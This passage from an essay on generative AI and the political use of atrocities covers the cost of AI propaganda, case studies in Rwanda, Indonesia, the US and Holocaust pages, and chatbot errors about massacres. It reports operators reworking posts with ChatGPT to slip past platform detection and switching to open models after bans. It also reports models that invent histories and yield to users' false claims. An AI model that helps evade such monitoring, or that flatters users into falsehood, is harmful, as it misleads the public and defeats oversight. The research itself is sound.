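| Written by hand | $0.40 | 100 | – | – |
| 0.2 | $0.45 | 100 | +12.5% | +3.8% |
| 0.5 | $0.18 | 40 | −55% | −16.5% |
| 0.9 | $0.10 | 22 | −75% | −22.5% |

If content takes up 30 per cent of a campaign's budget, cutting its cost by more than half reduces the total by only about 17 per cent, and even free content would reduce it by no more than 30. The rest goes on accounts that look real, on advertising, and on people who decide what to say and where. Musser left these costs out of the model but noted that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing content for it. The 30 per cent share is an assumption, but a plausible one. The Internet Research Agency's reported budget for 2014 was $10 million, with half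 set aside for cash payments, presumably wages, and some of its 600 employees were not writers.

How much more the campaign can publish with the saving depends on its other costs. If every additional post also needs more accounts and advertising, the same total budget pays for about 20 per cent more posts. If the existing accounts or website can carry more posts, the same content budget pays for 2.2 times as many. An established outlet therefore gains much more from cheap text than a new operation that still has to build an audience.

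AI companies can make their tools dearer for propagandists by detecting and banning them. Musser adds a term for this, Pλ, where λ is the chance that any one draft leads to a ban and P is the cost of getting round it, which he guesses at half an hour to two hours of work. In the example, with half the drafts usable and a ban costing $5 of labour, the company would have to catch about 2 per cent of drafts before hand-writing became cheaper again. But a banned propagandist can also switch to an open model, one that anybody can download and run. If 45 per cent of that model's drafts are usable, a post costs $0.20, so no amount of monitoring by the first company can push the price above that. (This assumes that running the open model costs the same per draft.)

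### Prices in 2026

The price of AI has fallen fast since Musser wrote. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the price fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a score of 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year. Neither figure comes from a test of persuasive writing. Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year at first to under 5-fold two years later. Short political posts need only a level that AI reached some time ago, so the slower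 rate probably applies to them.

The price per token makes little difference in Musser's model. He assumed that a post is about 40 tokens long, which cost $0.0024 with GPT-4 in 2023. In August 2026 Google charged developers $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.40 for the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Forty tokens from Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about a twentieth of a cent. In the worked example, replacing one cent per draft with that price lowers the cost of a usable post from $0.18 to $0.16. Cheaper tokens cannot lower it further, because the remaining 16 cents pay for the reviewer. The cost can also rise, because Google charges for the "thinking" tokens that a model generates before it answers. A thousand of them per draft bring the price of a draft back to about one cent.

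AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could change this by reducing the reviewing. Suppose an agent drafts the posts, discards its own bad ones and shows a person only a sample, so that the person gets through 50 times as many posts as they could write. Reviewing then costs less than a cent per draft. If 90 per cent of drafts are usable, a post costs 2 cents when a draft costs one cent to generate, and about 1 cent at the lower price. The price of AI therefore matters again once people do little of the work. *The Price of Progress* also finds that running the newest models becomes 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, as they grow and reason at greater length, which would raise costs for a campaign that insisted on the best agents.

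An agent that only writes cannot save more than the 30 per cent that the campaign spends on content. Larger savings would have to come from the other 70 per cent, through agents that also open accounts, choose targets and answer replies. Musser's model does not cover that work, so the biggest unknown in any update is how much agents reduce its cost.

### Pictures and film

A convincing picture of an event that nobody photographed used to require an artist, or actors and costumes. Google now lists generated images at 3 to 24 cents each, depending on the model and resolution. Most of these images will pass as real. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that American adults correctly identified about 71 per cent of images from early versions of the generator Midjourney, but only 54 per cent of those from models released since 2025, which is close to guessing. A specialist may still notice errors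 such as an incorrect uniform.

The cost of film is harder to estimate. Google charges about $0.10 for a second of generated video at modest resolution, or $6 a minute, but a usable minute costs more. *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026) describes how Kévin Mendiboure spent 242 hours on a single short film. If each shot lasted eight seconds, Google would charge about $2,600 for all of them. At $30 an hour, Mendiboure's time would be worth about $7,300. As with posts, labour costs more than computing because somebody has to review everything the tool produces and discard most of it.

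Longer films cost far more. Film Pro's *«Цифровая пленка» за миллионы* (2026), on a Russian film site, reports an estimate by the founder of Studio Meta-K, a South Korean AI studio, that the computing for a 100-minute film can already cost $366,000, or $3,660 a minute. That is about 600 times Google's list price. Producers seldom publish the cost of a filmed reconstruction, but the same article puts the budget of an average Asian film at around ten times the $366,000. Generating a film therefore looks much cheaper than shooting one, though the estimate excludes labour. The founder also warned that AI companies are selling below cost to win customers. A tenfold price rise would eliminate the saving.

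Documentary makers already use generative AI to show the past. Billy Corben and Alfred Spellman used it to remake *Cocaine Cowboys*, their 2006 film about the Miami drug trade, for roughly $200,000 (Barmack, 2026, *Documentary's Unlikely Lifeline*). They reworked nearly 4,000 shots, at about $50 each, and added scenes they could not have afforded to film. C21Media's *AH! Production and Balanga join forces on docs with AI recreations* reports that a French producer and a distributor are financing a slate of history and science documentaries with AI-assisted recreations. These are legitimate businesses, but a ministry or a political party can buy the same kind of scenes at the same price.

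The first premise therefore holds. The saving is solid for text and pictures and probably large for film, but in every case it is much smaller than the low price of computing suggests.

### What changed at DCWeekly

Cost models estimate what a propagandist could save by using generative tools. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a website that switched to them. DCWeekly, part of a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. By the time the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, it had helped to spread more than a dozen fabricated stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Members of the US Congress repeated one of them, which claimed that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

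The operators needed ordinary articles around these inventions to make the site look real. Until September 2023 they copied such articles almost word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September the wording became original, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere that day. Some articles contained notes that the operators had forgotten to delete. One named OpenAI's GPT-3 as the author, and another described the text as favouring Republicans and Trump over Democrats and Biden.

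Before the exposure, Wack and colleagues had downloaded nearly everything the site had ever published. They compared the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 before and after the switch, and found that daily output was 2.4 times as high afterwards. The site had published less in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier months before that as their baseline, which makes the estimate more conservative.

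The evidence on breadth is weaker than it looks. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the articles' vocabulary into 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of each article's mix, which is low when one topic dominates and high when several share the text. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55 per cent, though they call it almost twice as much. The measure also covers only the mix within each article, so a site could cover many more subjects without changing the average if each article kept to one. The change in sources is better evidence. After the switch, the operators drew on Fox News and on Russian state media, which the AI translated, and articles about guns, crime and international affairs became more common. The increase in articles about guns and crime persisted when Wack and colleagues controlled for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

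They then surveyed 880 American adults. Each read one of twenty articles about the war in Ukraine, ten of which the site had published before the switch and ten after it, then rated their agreement with the article's main claim and the site's credibility on five-point scales. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the claim than people who had not read them. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible either way. A survey of this size cannot prove that the two sets were equally persuasive, but professional propagandists wrote the older articles, and an early language model came close to matching them.

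The study covers one site with no comparison group, so it cannot show that AI caused the increase in output. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as their staff. The researchers also do not know what the operation cost. The articles were about current affairs rather than history, so the result applies to content about atrocities only if such content is no harder to write.

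DCWeekly had been copying articles, which takes almost no work, so AI cannot have saved it much on writing. The operators seem to have lacked suitable material. When they copied, they could use only sites that already had the slant they wanted. With a language model, they could take any story, in English or Russian, and add the slant themselves. They also had the AI score stories for importance, apparently to help choose which ones to use. The operators themselves produced the fabrications about Ukraine, which were the purpose of the site, and used the AI to supply the background.

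### Whether cost had been the limit

The second premise looks doubtful for governments, which flooded social media long before they had language models. Musser uses the size of the files that Twitter released about networks it removed between 2018 and 2021 to estimate that accounts linked to Serbia posted about 17 million tweets, as did those linked to Saudi Arabia, while those linked to Turkey posted about 15 million. At $0.44 each, ten million posts cost $4.4 million, a small sum for a government. Some of the networks paid less, since many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts were automated verses from the Quran.

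Other governments use existing employees to write propaganda. Musser cites an estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, largely through officials in many different offices. An official who writes posts between other duties adds little to the wage bill, so a language model saves the state money only if the state then employs fewer officials. Musser suspects that offices whose standing depends on staff size might therefore resist the tools. Private firms that sell propaganda to governments have a stronger motive to adopt them and are taking over more of the work.

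Figures on the Internet Research Agency also suggest that writing was not what limited its output. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that its team of 400 published almost 1,000 items a week at the height of the 2016 American campaign and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. That is two or three items per person per week, though managers expected at least five posts an hour. The weekly total and the hourly target probably count different things, but if the weekly total is even roughly right, most of the effort went into something other than writing.

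Cost also did not stop the political actors in the cases described earlier, and a language model does not make what they did noticeably cheaper. Gilad Erdan's yellow star cost almost nothing. Putin's speeches aired on state-controlled television channels, and the Budapest monument needed government permission to occupy a square.

However, cost did limit variety. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes "CopyPasta" campaigns, in which many accounts post the same message word for word, as some did to spread the false claim that Joe Biden stole the 2020 election. This makes a slogan look popular at almost no cost, but identical posts are easy for platforms to find and delete. Writing ten thousand different versions by hand would cost $4,000 at the worked example's rate, while a language model can produce them for a few dollars if nobody checks them. Language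 models also reduce the cost of writing for different countries. A ministry that wanted to tell the story of a massacre differently to Poles, Germans and Israelis used to need writers who knew each country's sensitivities. Musser notes that stilted phrasing has often exposed foreign operations.

The hours listed in the table may matter more to a minister than the costs, because a political actor who instrumentalises an atrocity is usually working towards a date. If an anniversary falls three weeks before a vote, even a rich government cannot get a conventional drama-documentary written, cast and filmed in time.

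Even where generative tools offer a real saving, political actors may be slow to adopt them. Analysts predicted in the 2010s that Russia would release a wave of deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people), but deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed. Musser concludes that ease of use may influence propagandists more than capability, and that some will settle for whatever works. By 2023, networks of Twitter accounts were already posting ChatGPT's standard refusals by mistake, which suggests that their owners had adopted the tool without reading its output.

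### What small parties and movements gain

Parties and movements that lack cheap writers and their own broadcasters may gain the most, since governments already had both. One reason is that AI help saves more money where wages are higher. If the other numbers in the worked example stay the same, a party in a rich country that pays its staff $20 an hour spends $2.00 on a hand-written post and $0.82 on one with AI help. It saves $1.18 per post, more than five times as much as an employer who pays $4 an hour. A small campaign can also avoid most fixed costs by using a commercial chatbot. Musser found that training a language model from scratch would be worth the cost only above roughly 410 million posts, which would be too many even for most states.

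The savings are greatest for film. *Panfilov's 28 Men* (2016), a Russian war film about a Soviet legend of 1941, began as a private project, and its makers spent years raising money. Some 35,000 people donated about 35 million roubles, but the film still needed support from the culture ministry. Judging by Mendiboure's experience, a similar group today could generate scenes of a battle or a massacre for a few thousand dollars and several weeks of one person's work. It also wouldn't need the ministry's approval, so cheap film could help people whose dead the state refuses to commemorate.

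Generative tools save less money for movements that rely on volunteers. Their writers are unpaid, so w is zero and a labour-saving tool saves no cash, although it lets the same volunteers post more. A small party also usually has few accounts, little money for advertising and no television channel, so the other 70 per cent of the budget is the harder part for it to find. A cheaply made film about a massacre does the party little good if only its own members watch it.

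## Generated historical content in political campaigns

The low price of generative tools is not evidence that anyone has used them to exploit an atrocity. Commentators tend to lump together three kinds of case: generated content about an atrocity, other generated political history, and generated propaganda for governments whose legitimacy depends on the memory of an atrocity. One of the best-documented campaigns is of the third kind and contained little historical content.

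### The pro-Kagame network

At the end of May 2024 Forbidden Stories, a Paris-based network of investigative journalists, published *Rwanda Classified*, a series on the suspicious death of the Rwandan reporter John Williams Ntwali and on Paul Kagame's treatment of his critics. Hostile posts soon flooded the series' hashtag on X, #RwandaClassified. *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024) identified 464 accounts behind these posts and found that they had posted more than 650,000 messages since January. The accounts produced 44 per cent of the posts with the hashtag in the days after the series appeared, according to a follow-up for Forbidden Stories (Hervada, 2025).

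Africa Confidential's *Pro-Kigali propagandists caught using Artificial Intelligence tools* (2024) reports that some operators carelessly pasted ChatGPT's reply into X along with the posts, including one reply that offered "50 content ideas for thanking RPF Inkotanyi", the ruling party. Others forgot to delete the number that showed a post came from a list. Most messages went out during office hours, with fewer at weekends, which suggests that people posted them as part of a job. ChatGPT turned one theme into dozens of slightly different posts, which were harder for X to match than the identical "CopyPasta" of earlier campaigns. But Wack told Hervada that "there aren't 1,000 ways of wording a single idea", so the volume of posts still made the campaign detectable.

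It is less certain who ordered the campaign. Wack and his co-authors describe the network as aligned with the ruling party. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) links the ChatGPT accounts the company banned to individuals in Rwanda, but does not name the government. VOA's *AI helps expose AI-generated disinformation in Rwandan presidential campaign* (2024) attributes the campaign to Kagame's government, which is plausible but goes further than either investigation.

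Some accounts posted hundreds of times an hour in English, French and Kinyarwanda, but hardly anyone responded. OpenAI found no post with more than nine likes, replies or shares, and many had none. Before the presidential election of July 2024, which Kagame won with 99 per cent of the vote, the network's hashtags sometimes reached the top ten trends in Rwanda, but other people were using them too. Wack thinks the operators wanted to make the investigation harder to find, and filling nearly half of a hashtag with one network's posts does this even if nobody likes them. Extra content can therefore work by obscuring other material, so the premise that it must reach people is too narrow.

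The bans did not end the campaign. In January 2025 the M23, a rebel group that Rwanda supports with troops, seized Goma, the largest city in eastern Congo. On 5 February one of the accounts on the Clemson list posted 40 messages in 11 minutes calling for sanctions against Congo. Another account used pictures generated with Grok, X's AI system, to show the presidents of South Africa and Congo sitting on heaps of minerals. It posted them shortly after 13 South African soldiers had died on a mission supporting the Congolese army. That week Kagame told CNN that he did not know whether his troops were in Congo. The Human Rights Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, reports that he admitted a year later to misleading the interviewer.

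### How much of it was about the genocide

According to the French research institute Ifri (2026), Kagame's diplomats have spent three decades promoting Rwanda as a model of reconstruction after genocide. The network was also active in April 2024, during the thirtieth anniversary. One would expect it to have invoked the genocide constantly.

The published figures do not support this. VOA reports that 52 per cent of the content concerned the conflict in Congo and 16 per cent attacked Kagame's critics, while the rest praised his achievements. Commemoration is not listed as a category. The network also tried to change the subject, for instance to the European football clubs that Rwanda sponsors.

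The posts evoked the 1994 genocide indirectly, through references to the FDLR, a mainly Hutu militia in eastern Congo whose founders included perpetrators of the genocide. The hashtag #DisarmFDLR appeared in more than 145,000 posts, about 22 per cent of the total, and many others accused Congo's president, Félix Tshisekedi, of working with the militia. Kagame has justified sending troops into Congo by citing the presence there of Rwandan rebels with "the ideology of genocide". An analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation calls it dishonest to present these rebels as an imminent threat, but adds that the story resonates deeply in Rwanda.

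It is debatable whether a demand to disarm the FDLR counts as using the memory of the genocide. UN investigators accuse the militia of executions, abductions and sexual violence, so someone could make the same demand without thinking of the genocide. But the slogan also offered a justification for a war in which UN experts counted 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan soldiers, and that justification is persuasive largely because of what some of the militia's founders did in the genocide. Up to about a quarter of the messages can fairly be read as alluding to the genocide, and few, if any, as commemorating it.

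One image comes closer to instrumentalisation because it equates a current opponent with the perpetrators, as Putin did with the government in Kyiv. It shows the face of Victoire Ingabire on the body of a militia fighter with a machine gun. Rwanda had jailed Ingabire after she asked for Hutu victims to be remembered too. The image's maker probably combined AI templates with ordinary photo editing.

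People who defended the memory of the genocide mostly did so under their own names. Academics, journalists and campaigners criticised the Forbidden Stories series in an opinion piece, *« Rwanda Classified »*, for the magazine *Jeune Afrique*. Mwasa (2025) describes young Rwandans who try to get TikTok accounts closed when they believe the owners deny the genocide. Generated content also appears in commemoration, sometimes innocently. *From RTLM to Social Media* (Kamanzi, 2026), an article for the thirty-second anniversary on how the media spread hatred, includes an illustration captioned "AI Generated Photo".

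A regime can run a campaign like this without a genocide in its past. The Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa’s strongmen stay in power* describes hundreds of fake clips in which pop stars and Donald Trump endorse Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a 2022 coup. The Rwandan network is evidence that governments use language models for propaganda, but only weak evidence that they use them to exploit atrocities.

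### Suharto asks for votes

On the night of 30 September 1965, Indonesian soldiers kidnapped and killed six generals and threw their bodies down a well at Lubang Buaya, in Jakarta. General Suharto blamed the Communist Party, took control of the army and oversaw a purge by soldiers and militias. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* puts the number of people they killed at between 200,000 and 800,000. Suharto ruled until 1998. In the later part of his rule, state television broadcast a four-and-a-half-hour drama about the murdered generals every year, and schoolchildren had to watch it. Indonesia still commemorates the generals at the well, and President Prabowo Subianto paid tribute there on 1 October 2026, according to Antara News' *Prabowo pays tribute at Lubang Buaya on Pancasila Day* (2026). Vann's *After Gestapu monuments a Gestok memorial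 must follow* (2026) calls for a memorial to the people who died in the purge.

In early January 2024, five weeks before Indonesia's general election, Erwin Aksa, deputy chairman of Golkar, the party that had kept Suharto in power, posted a three-minute video on X. In it, an AI-generated likeness of Suharto, who died in 2008, uses a cloned voice to introduce himself as the second president and invite viewers "to elect representatives of the people from Golkar". The video had 4.7 million views on X, according to Chen's CNN report, *AI ‘resurrects’ long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering*. Aksa said that the video was a reminder of how much each vote counts, and that he was proud of Suharto for developing the country. Critics called it immoral to make a dead man campaign, and the election commission had no rules on AI.

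Golkar's choice for president was Prabowo, a former general under Suharto and once his son-in-law. Prabowo won, and Golkar's share of the parliamentary vote rose from 12 to 15 per cent. Nobody can say whether the Suharto video contributed to either result, and its view count is a weak measure of how many voters saw it. *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) reports a survey of a representative sample of Indonesians, which did not cover the Suharto video but asked about two other deepfakes that had gone viral in the same campaign. Only 23 and 19 per cent of respondents had come across them.

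The video meets two conditions of the definition of instrumentalisation, since Golkar wanted votes and the vote was close. A change in remembrance, which the definition also requires, is harder to find. Suharto's likeness talks about progress and the party and leaves out the killings, but Indonesian governments had left them out for nearly sixty years, so the election explains why Golkar made the video but not the omission. Survivors still have good reason to object to seeing a friendly Suharto on their phones. A retired officer told Chen he feared that Suharto's ideology was becoming popular again, not that anyone would think Suharto was alive.

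Suharto's rehabilitation since then has relied on older methods. On 10 November 2025 Prabowo declared him a national hero, despite protests from more than 80 historians and other public figures (Human Rights Watch, *Indonesia’s President Declares Late Dictator Soeharto a ‘National Hero’*, 2025). In June 2026 more than a thousand people sketched his portrait in a contest held by the education ministry and a Jakarta university to mark the 105th anniversary of his birth (Okezone, *Pecahkan Rekor Muri, Lebih dari Seribu Orang Menggambar Soeharto*, 2026). An official title carries the authority of the state and is likely to outlast any video. Asia News Network (2025) cites a consultancy's finding that 80 per cent of Facebook posts about the title were positive, but a network like the Rwandan one could produce such a figure by itself.

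### The founders' videos

In the summer of 2025 the White House opened the Founders Museum, an exhibition in the office building next door, for the coming 250th anniversary of American independence. PragerU, a conservative media organisation, produced it with the Department of Education. Visitors see portraits of the men who signed the Declaration of Independence. When they scan a code with their phones, an AI-animated video shows the man in the portrait talking about himself.

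In his video, John Adams tells viewers that facts do not care about "our feelings", a line made famous by the commentator Ben Shapiro, a PragerU presenter. The real Adams said something similar when he defended the British soldiers who had fired on a crowd in Boston in 1770. He told the jury that "facts are stubborn things", whatever their wishes or passions. The video roughly preserves his view but replaces his words with a slogan from a present-day political dispute, and viewers who know neither quotation will think the slogan is his.

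PragerU's chief executive, Marissa Streit, told NPR (2025) that White House experts and PragerU scholars had worked together on the scripts, drawing on widely used historical sources. Brendan Gillis of the American Historical Association objected that the exhibition concentrates on a few people's experiences and makes them look like the whole of the Revolution. In *Why PragerU Doesn’t Belong in the White House*, Tisby calls its history "conveniently cleansed" and cites as an example the video of Thomas Jefferson, who enslaved more than 600 people in his lifetime.

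Slavery was an atrocity, so the exhibition's treatment of it is relevant here. But the exhibition celebrates a founding, and the American right has told the story this way for generations. It also seems intended more to change what schools teach in the long term than to gain an advantage before a particular date. A museum could have hired actors to deliver the same scripts, but AI made it cheap to animate dozens of portraits, including some of men so obscure that nobody would have paid an actor to play them.

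### Invented victims

The clearest examples of generated content about an atrocity come from people with no political aim. The Auschwitz Memorial posts photographs and short biographies of victims on social media, often on their birthdays. In 2025 it warned that Facebook pages were copying these posts and replacing the photographs with AI-generated portraits. Some pages also invented victims, such as a curly-haired Berlin girl on a tricycle. Others showed scenes for which no photograph exists, such as a prisoner playing the violin inside the camp.

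A BBC investigation in August 2025 traced many of the images to a group of content creators in Pakistan. Meta, which owns Facebook, pays selected users for posts that attract many views, as Holocaust stories do. One member of the group claimed to have earned $20,000 from such schemes. The Auschwitz Memorial's spokesman, Paweł Sawicki, described the posts as a strange emotional game. The memorial said the images disrespected the victims, and asked users not to share them and to follow accounts that publish authentic material.

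In January 2026, German concentration camp memorials and documentation centres published an open letter asking social media platforms to act without waiting for users to complain, label generated images and stop paying the people who post them. According to the letter, some of the makers want attention and money, while others want to blur the facts and swap the roles of victim and perpetrator. Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, backed the demands.

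Under the definition used here, the Pakistani pages distort the Holocaust but do not instrumentalise it, because no political actor gains from them. They can still do great harm. Fewer than 40,000 of the SS's registration photographs from Auschwitz survive, and the SS never photographed most of the Jews it murdered there, because it sent them straight to the gas chambers. Invented faces take the place of these missing photographs and give deniers actual forgeries to cite.

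Political uses of generated atrocity content are harder to find. In 2024, far-right accounts circulated AI-generated English versions of Hitler's speeches in an imitation of his voice. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, counted about 25 million views in a few weeks for posts that translated his speeches, excused him or glorified him. The accounts belonged to a loose movement rather than a party. Far-right parties such as Alternative for Germany publish many generated images, but these are mostly about immigration.

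Governments have kept to conventional means at several anniversaries and disputes where heavy use of generated material might have been expected. When the UN General Assembly voted on a day of remembrance for Srebrenica in May 2024, Belgrade's tallest tower displayed the message that Serbs were not a genocidal people. Russia marks Victory Day with a parade and hours of state television. In China, the most influential work on the Nanjing massacre in 2025 was *Dead to Rights*, a conventional feature film that earned more than $400 million. That December, during a dispute with Japan over Taiwan, a Chinese military command marked Nanjing's memorial day with a picture of a bloody sword beheading a skeleton in a Japanese army cap. Software may have generated the picture, but a staff illustrator could have drawn it in an afternoon. These cases are consistent with doubts that cost had ever held governments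 back.

Some propagandists also use AI to post about ongoing atrocities. Jones's *Nobody Talks Like This* lists 50 accounts, almost certainly using AI, that blame Sudan's suffering on its army and the Muslim Brotherhood and praise the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates deny arming the Rapid Support Forces, which are fighting the army and have carried out massacres of their own. There is no memorial to manipulate yet, but posts like these could affect whom people blame when they build one.

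### Hidden and openly artificial content

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), which shares its main title with the DCWeekly study, tests an assumption made in most discussion of AI and politics, that the danger lies in fakes people mistake for the real thing. It draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 national elections. They included fact-checkers, officials and others who counter propaganda in both places, as well as influencers and consultants who make it in India. Fact-checkers in both places had prepared for a wave of deepfakes but saw few. They saw many other uses of AI, which the study sorts by whether the creator hides the AI and whether the content flatters or attacks its subject. The examples below mostly come from the cases above.

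| | Openly artificial | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters its subject | "Soft fake": Suharto asking for votes | "Auth fake": a speech that the politician's own campaign dubs into another language |
| Attacks its subject | "Deep roast": two presidents perched on heaps of minerals | "Deepfake": Ingabire's face on a fighter's body |

Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious on purpose. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, described making an image of a candidate more cartoonish so that nobody would take it for a photograph. People who share the story behind the image, he said, "do not care whether the image is real". Creators also feared defamation suits and losing the reputation that brought them work. Daepp and colleagues conclude that these creators wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them.

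The Suharto video supports that conclusion. It could remind viewers of a leader they missed without convincing them that he was alive. The founders' videos work in the same way, since everyone knows that the talking portraits are not real. But viewers who know that a likeness is artificial may still trust what it says, and the label "AI-generated" does not disclose that the video's Adams is quoting Ben Shapiro. A film that openly reconstructs a massacre could also leave out half the victims, as could an exhibition of authentic photographs.

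The Rwandan posts do not fit the table well because most of them did not depict anyone. Daepp and colleagues call such reworded CopyPasta "AIPasta". An Indian influencer told them that the varied wording keeps fact-checkers from noticing a paid campaign. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared floods of such posts to an attack that overloads a website until nobody else can use it. These campaigns depend on deceiving readers about how many people hold a view, though every statement in a post may be true.

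The study has weaknesses on this point. Creators have an interest in telling researchers that they do not deceive. The study included no interviews with creators in Taiwan, where foreign operations are a bigger concern, and all its interviews took place before the video generators of 2025 and 2026 existed. Invented Holocaust victims are a clear exception to the general finding, because posts about them earn nothing if readers know the victims are fictional.

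Two of the restraints that Daepp and colleagues describe, fact-checking and the fear of lawsuits, are probably weaker for history than for current politics, and neither deters anonymous posters abroad. Indian creators feared being sued by the people they depicted, but in many countries the law doesn't protect the dead from defamation. Fact-checkers also rely on context. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, knew that a video of an American politician endorsing a Taiwanese party was fake because newspapers around the world would have reported the endorsement. A lack of news coverage doesn't show whether a supposed photograph from 1943 is fake. A historian has to check the uniform, the building and the archive it is said to come from, which takes much longer than generating the picture.

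## How language models answer questions about atrocities

Some people now use chatbots to learn about atrocities. *The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 18.6 per cent of American and 12.7 per cent of German respondents had used one to learn about the Holocaust. Developers and governments can deliberately shape a chatbot's answers, but it can also give a false account that nobody intended. Such an error may be distortion, like a tour guide's mistaken death toll, but it is not instrumentalisation. It can still help a political actor, whose speechwriter may receive a convenient version of an event without asking for it.

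### Why a model misstates an atrocity

A language model builds its answer from words that are probable given its training text, so it tends to be accurate about events that many people have written about accurately. Some massacres have left only a few pages online, a gap that researchers call a data void. *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a report for UNESCO, describes how Bard, Google's first chatbot, answered questions about the 1941 massacres in Liubar, a small town in Ukraine. Bard filled the gap with details of the far better known shootings at Babyn Yar, and so misstated how the victims died and whether Ukrainian collaborators took part.

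The same process can produce accounts of a whole series of crimes that never happened. ChatGPT once described a "Holocaust by drowning", a campaign in which the Nazis and their helpers supposedly drowned Jews in rivers and lakes. There was no such campaign, but the term sounds plausible because historians call the mass shootings in Eastern Europe the "Holocaust by bullets", and Romanian soldiers did drown Jews in the Dniester in 1941.

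Language models have plenty of text about famous events to learn from, but the texts may contradict each other. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) compares how five language editions of Wikipedia, a common source of training data, describe three disputed events in Romanian history. The editions' accounts of a battle in 1330 shared only 2 of 119 citations. Models invented a consensus when given an ordinary request, but scored almost perfectly for neutrality when told to keep the disagreement and attribute each view.

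The language of a question also affects the answer. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven models in twelve languages who had made 21 disputed inventions and discoveries, and collected 75,896 answers. The Russian physicist Alexander Popov, who has a claim to inventing the radio, appeared in 85 per cent of answers in Russian but only about half of those in other languages. Famous English-speaking inventors appeared almost every time in every language. Only 4.6 per cent of all answers presented one claimant as settled fact, so the language mostly affected which claimants the models mentioned. If answers about massacres follow the same pattern, some victims will appear reliably only when people ask in the victims' own language.

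Models also tend to agree with the user. Developers fine-tune them on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give higher ratings to answers that match their views. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports a study, backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which fifteen models answered climate questions accurately at first but gave way when the user objected. A user who denies that a massacre happened puts the same kind of pressure on a model.

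### What the first chatbots got wrong

In a 2024 report published by UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, Makhortykh lists five main concerns: chatbots that invent facts, deepfakes that pass for evidence, extremists who manipulate models into producing hate speech, biased data that promotes denial, and a narrowing of attention to the Holocaust's best-known places. He adds that deniers could dismiss genuine recordings as AI-generated once everybody knows such fakes exist. IHRA's *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory* quotes Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, who feared an "explosive spread of antisemitism".

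Much of the evidence in the report concerns older technology. The finding that 60 to 80 per cent of the top image results for "Holocaust" showed Auschwitz comes from a study of search engines. The claim that four in five young people use AI several times a day comes from a 2022 UN study. ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year, so few of them can have been using chatbots. The examples of generated falsehoods are real but scattered. In one, an app called Historical Figures let users chat with an imitation of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, and generated replies saying that he had tried to prevent violence against Jews.

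Several of the report's examples come from a set of 74 questions about crimes against Jews, Poles and Ukrainians in wartime Ukraine. Makhortykh and colleagues give the full results in *High-Risk Memories*. In September 2023 they put the questions to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They then compared the 666 answers with a baseline drawn from the work of Western and Ukrainian historians.

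The best combinations of chatbot and language matched the baseline only about half the time, and Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian did so about 30 per cent of the time or less. Accuracy was highest on general questions about the Holocaust, at about 70 per cent for Bard and ChatGPT in English. It was lowest on questions about crimes against Ukrainians, and none of ChatGPT's answers to these in Ukrainian was fully correct.

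Bard added false details in its answers to more than half of the questions, from wrong dates to quotations from invented witnesses. Some of these details supported a nationalist view of history, although nobody had asked Bard to defend anyone. Bard wrote that the Germans arrested Stepan Bandera because he refused to fight the Soviet Union, but they arrested him after his followers had proclaimed a Ukrainian state. It also described the Lviv pogrom as the only time Ukrainians took part in killing Jews, which leaves out the auxiliary police at Babyn Yar.

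The language of the question also affected which massacres the chatbots moralised about. Many answers called a massacre a "dark chapter" or ended with a lesson about tolerance. More than 80 per cent of Bard's English answers about particular massacres of Poles contained a moral judgement, four times the share in Russian. Bing Chat condemned crimes against Ukrainians in more than 60 per cent of its Ukrainian answers and in none of its English ones. A Ukrainian and a British reader could therefore have learned the same death toll but formed different views of how wrong the crime was.

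These figures are out of date, because Bard and Bing Chat have been renamed and newer models have replaced the ones behind all three chatbots. The researchers asked each question only once per chatbot in each language, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

### Four atrocities in two languages

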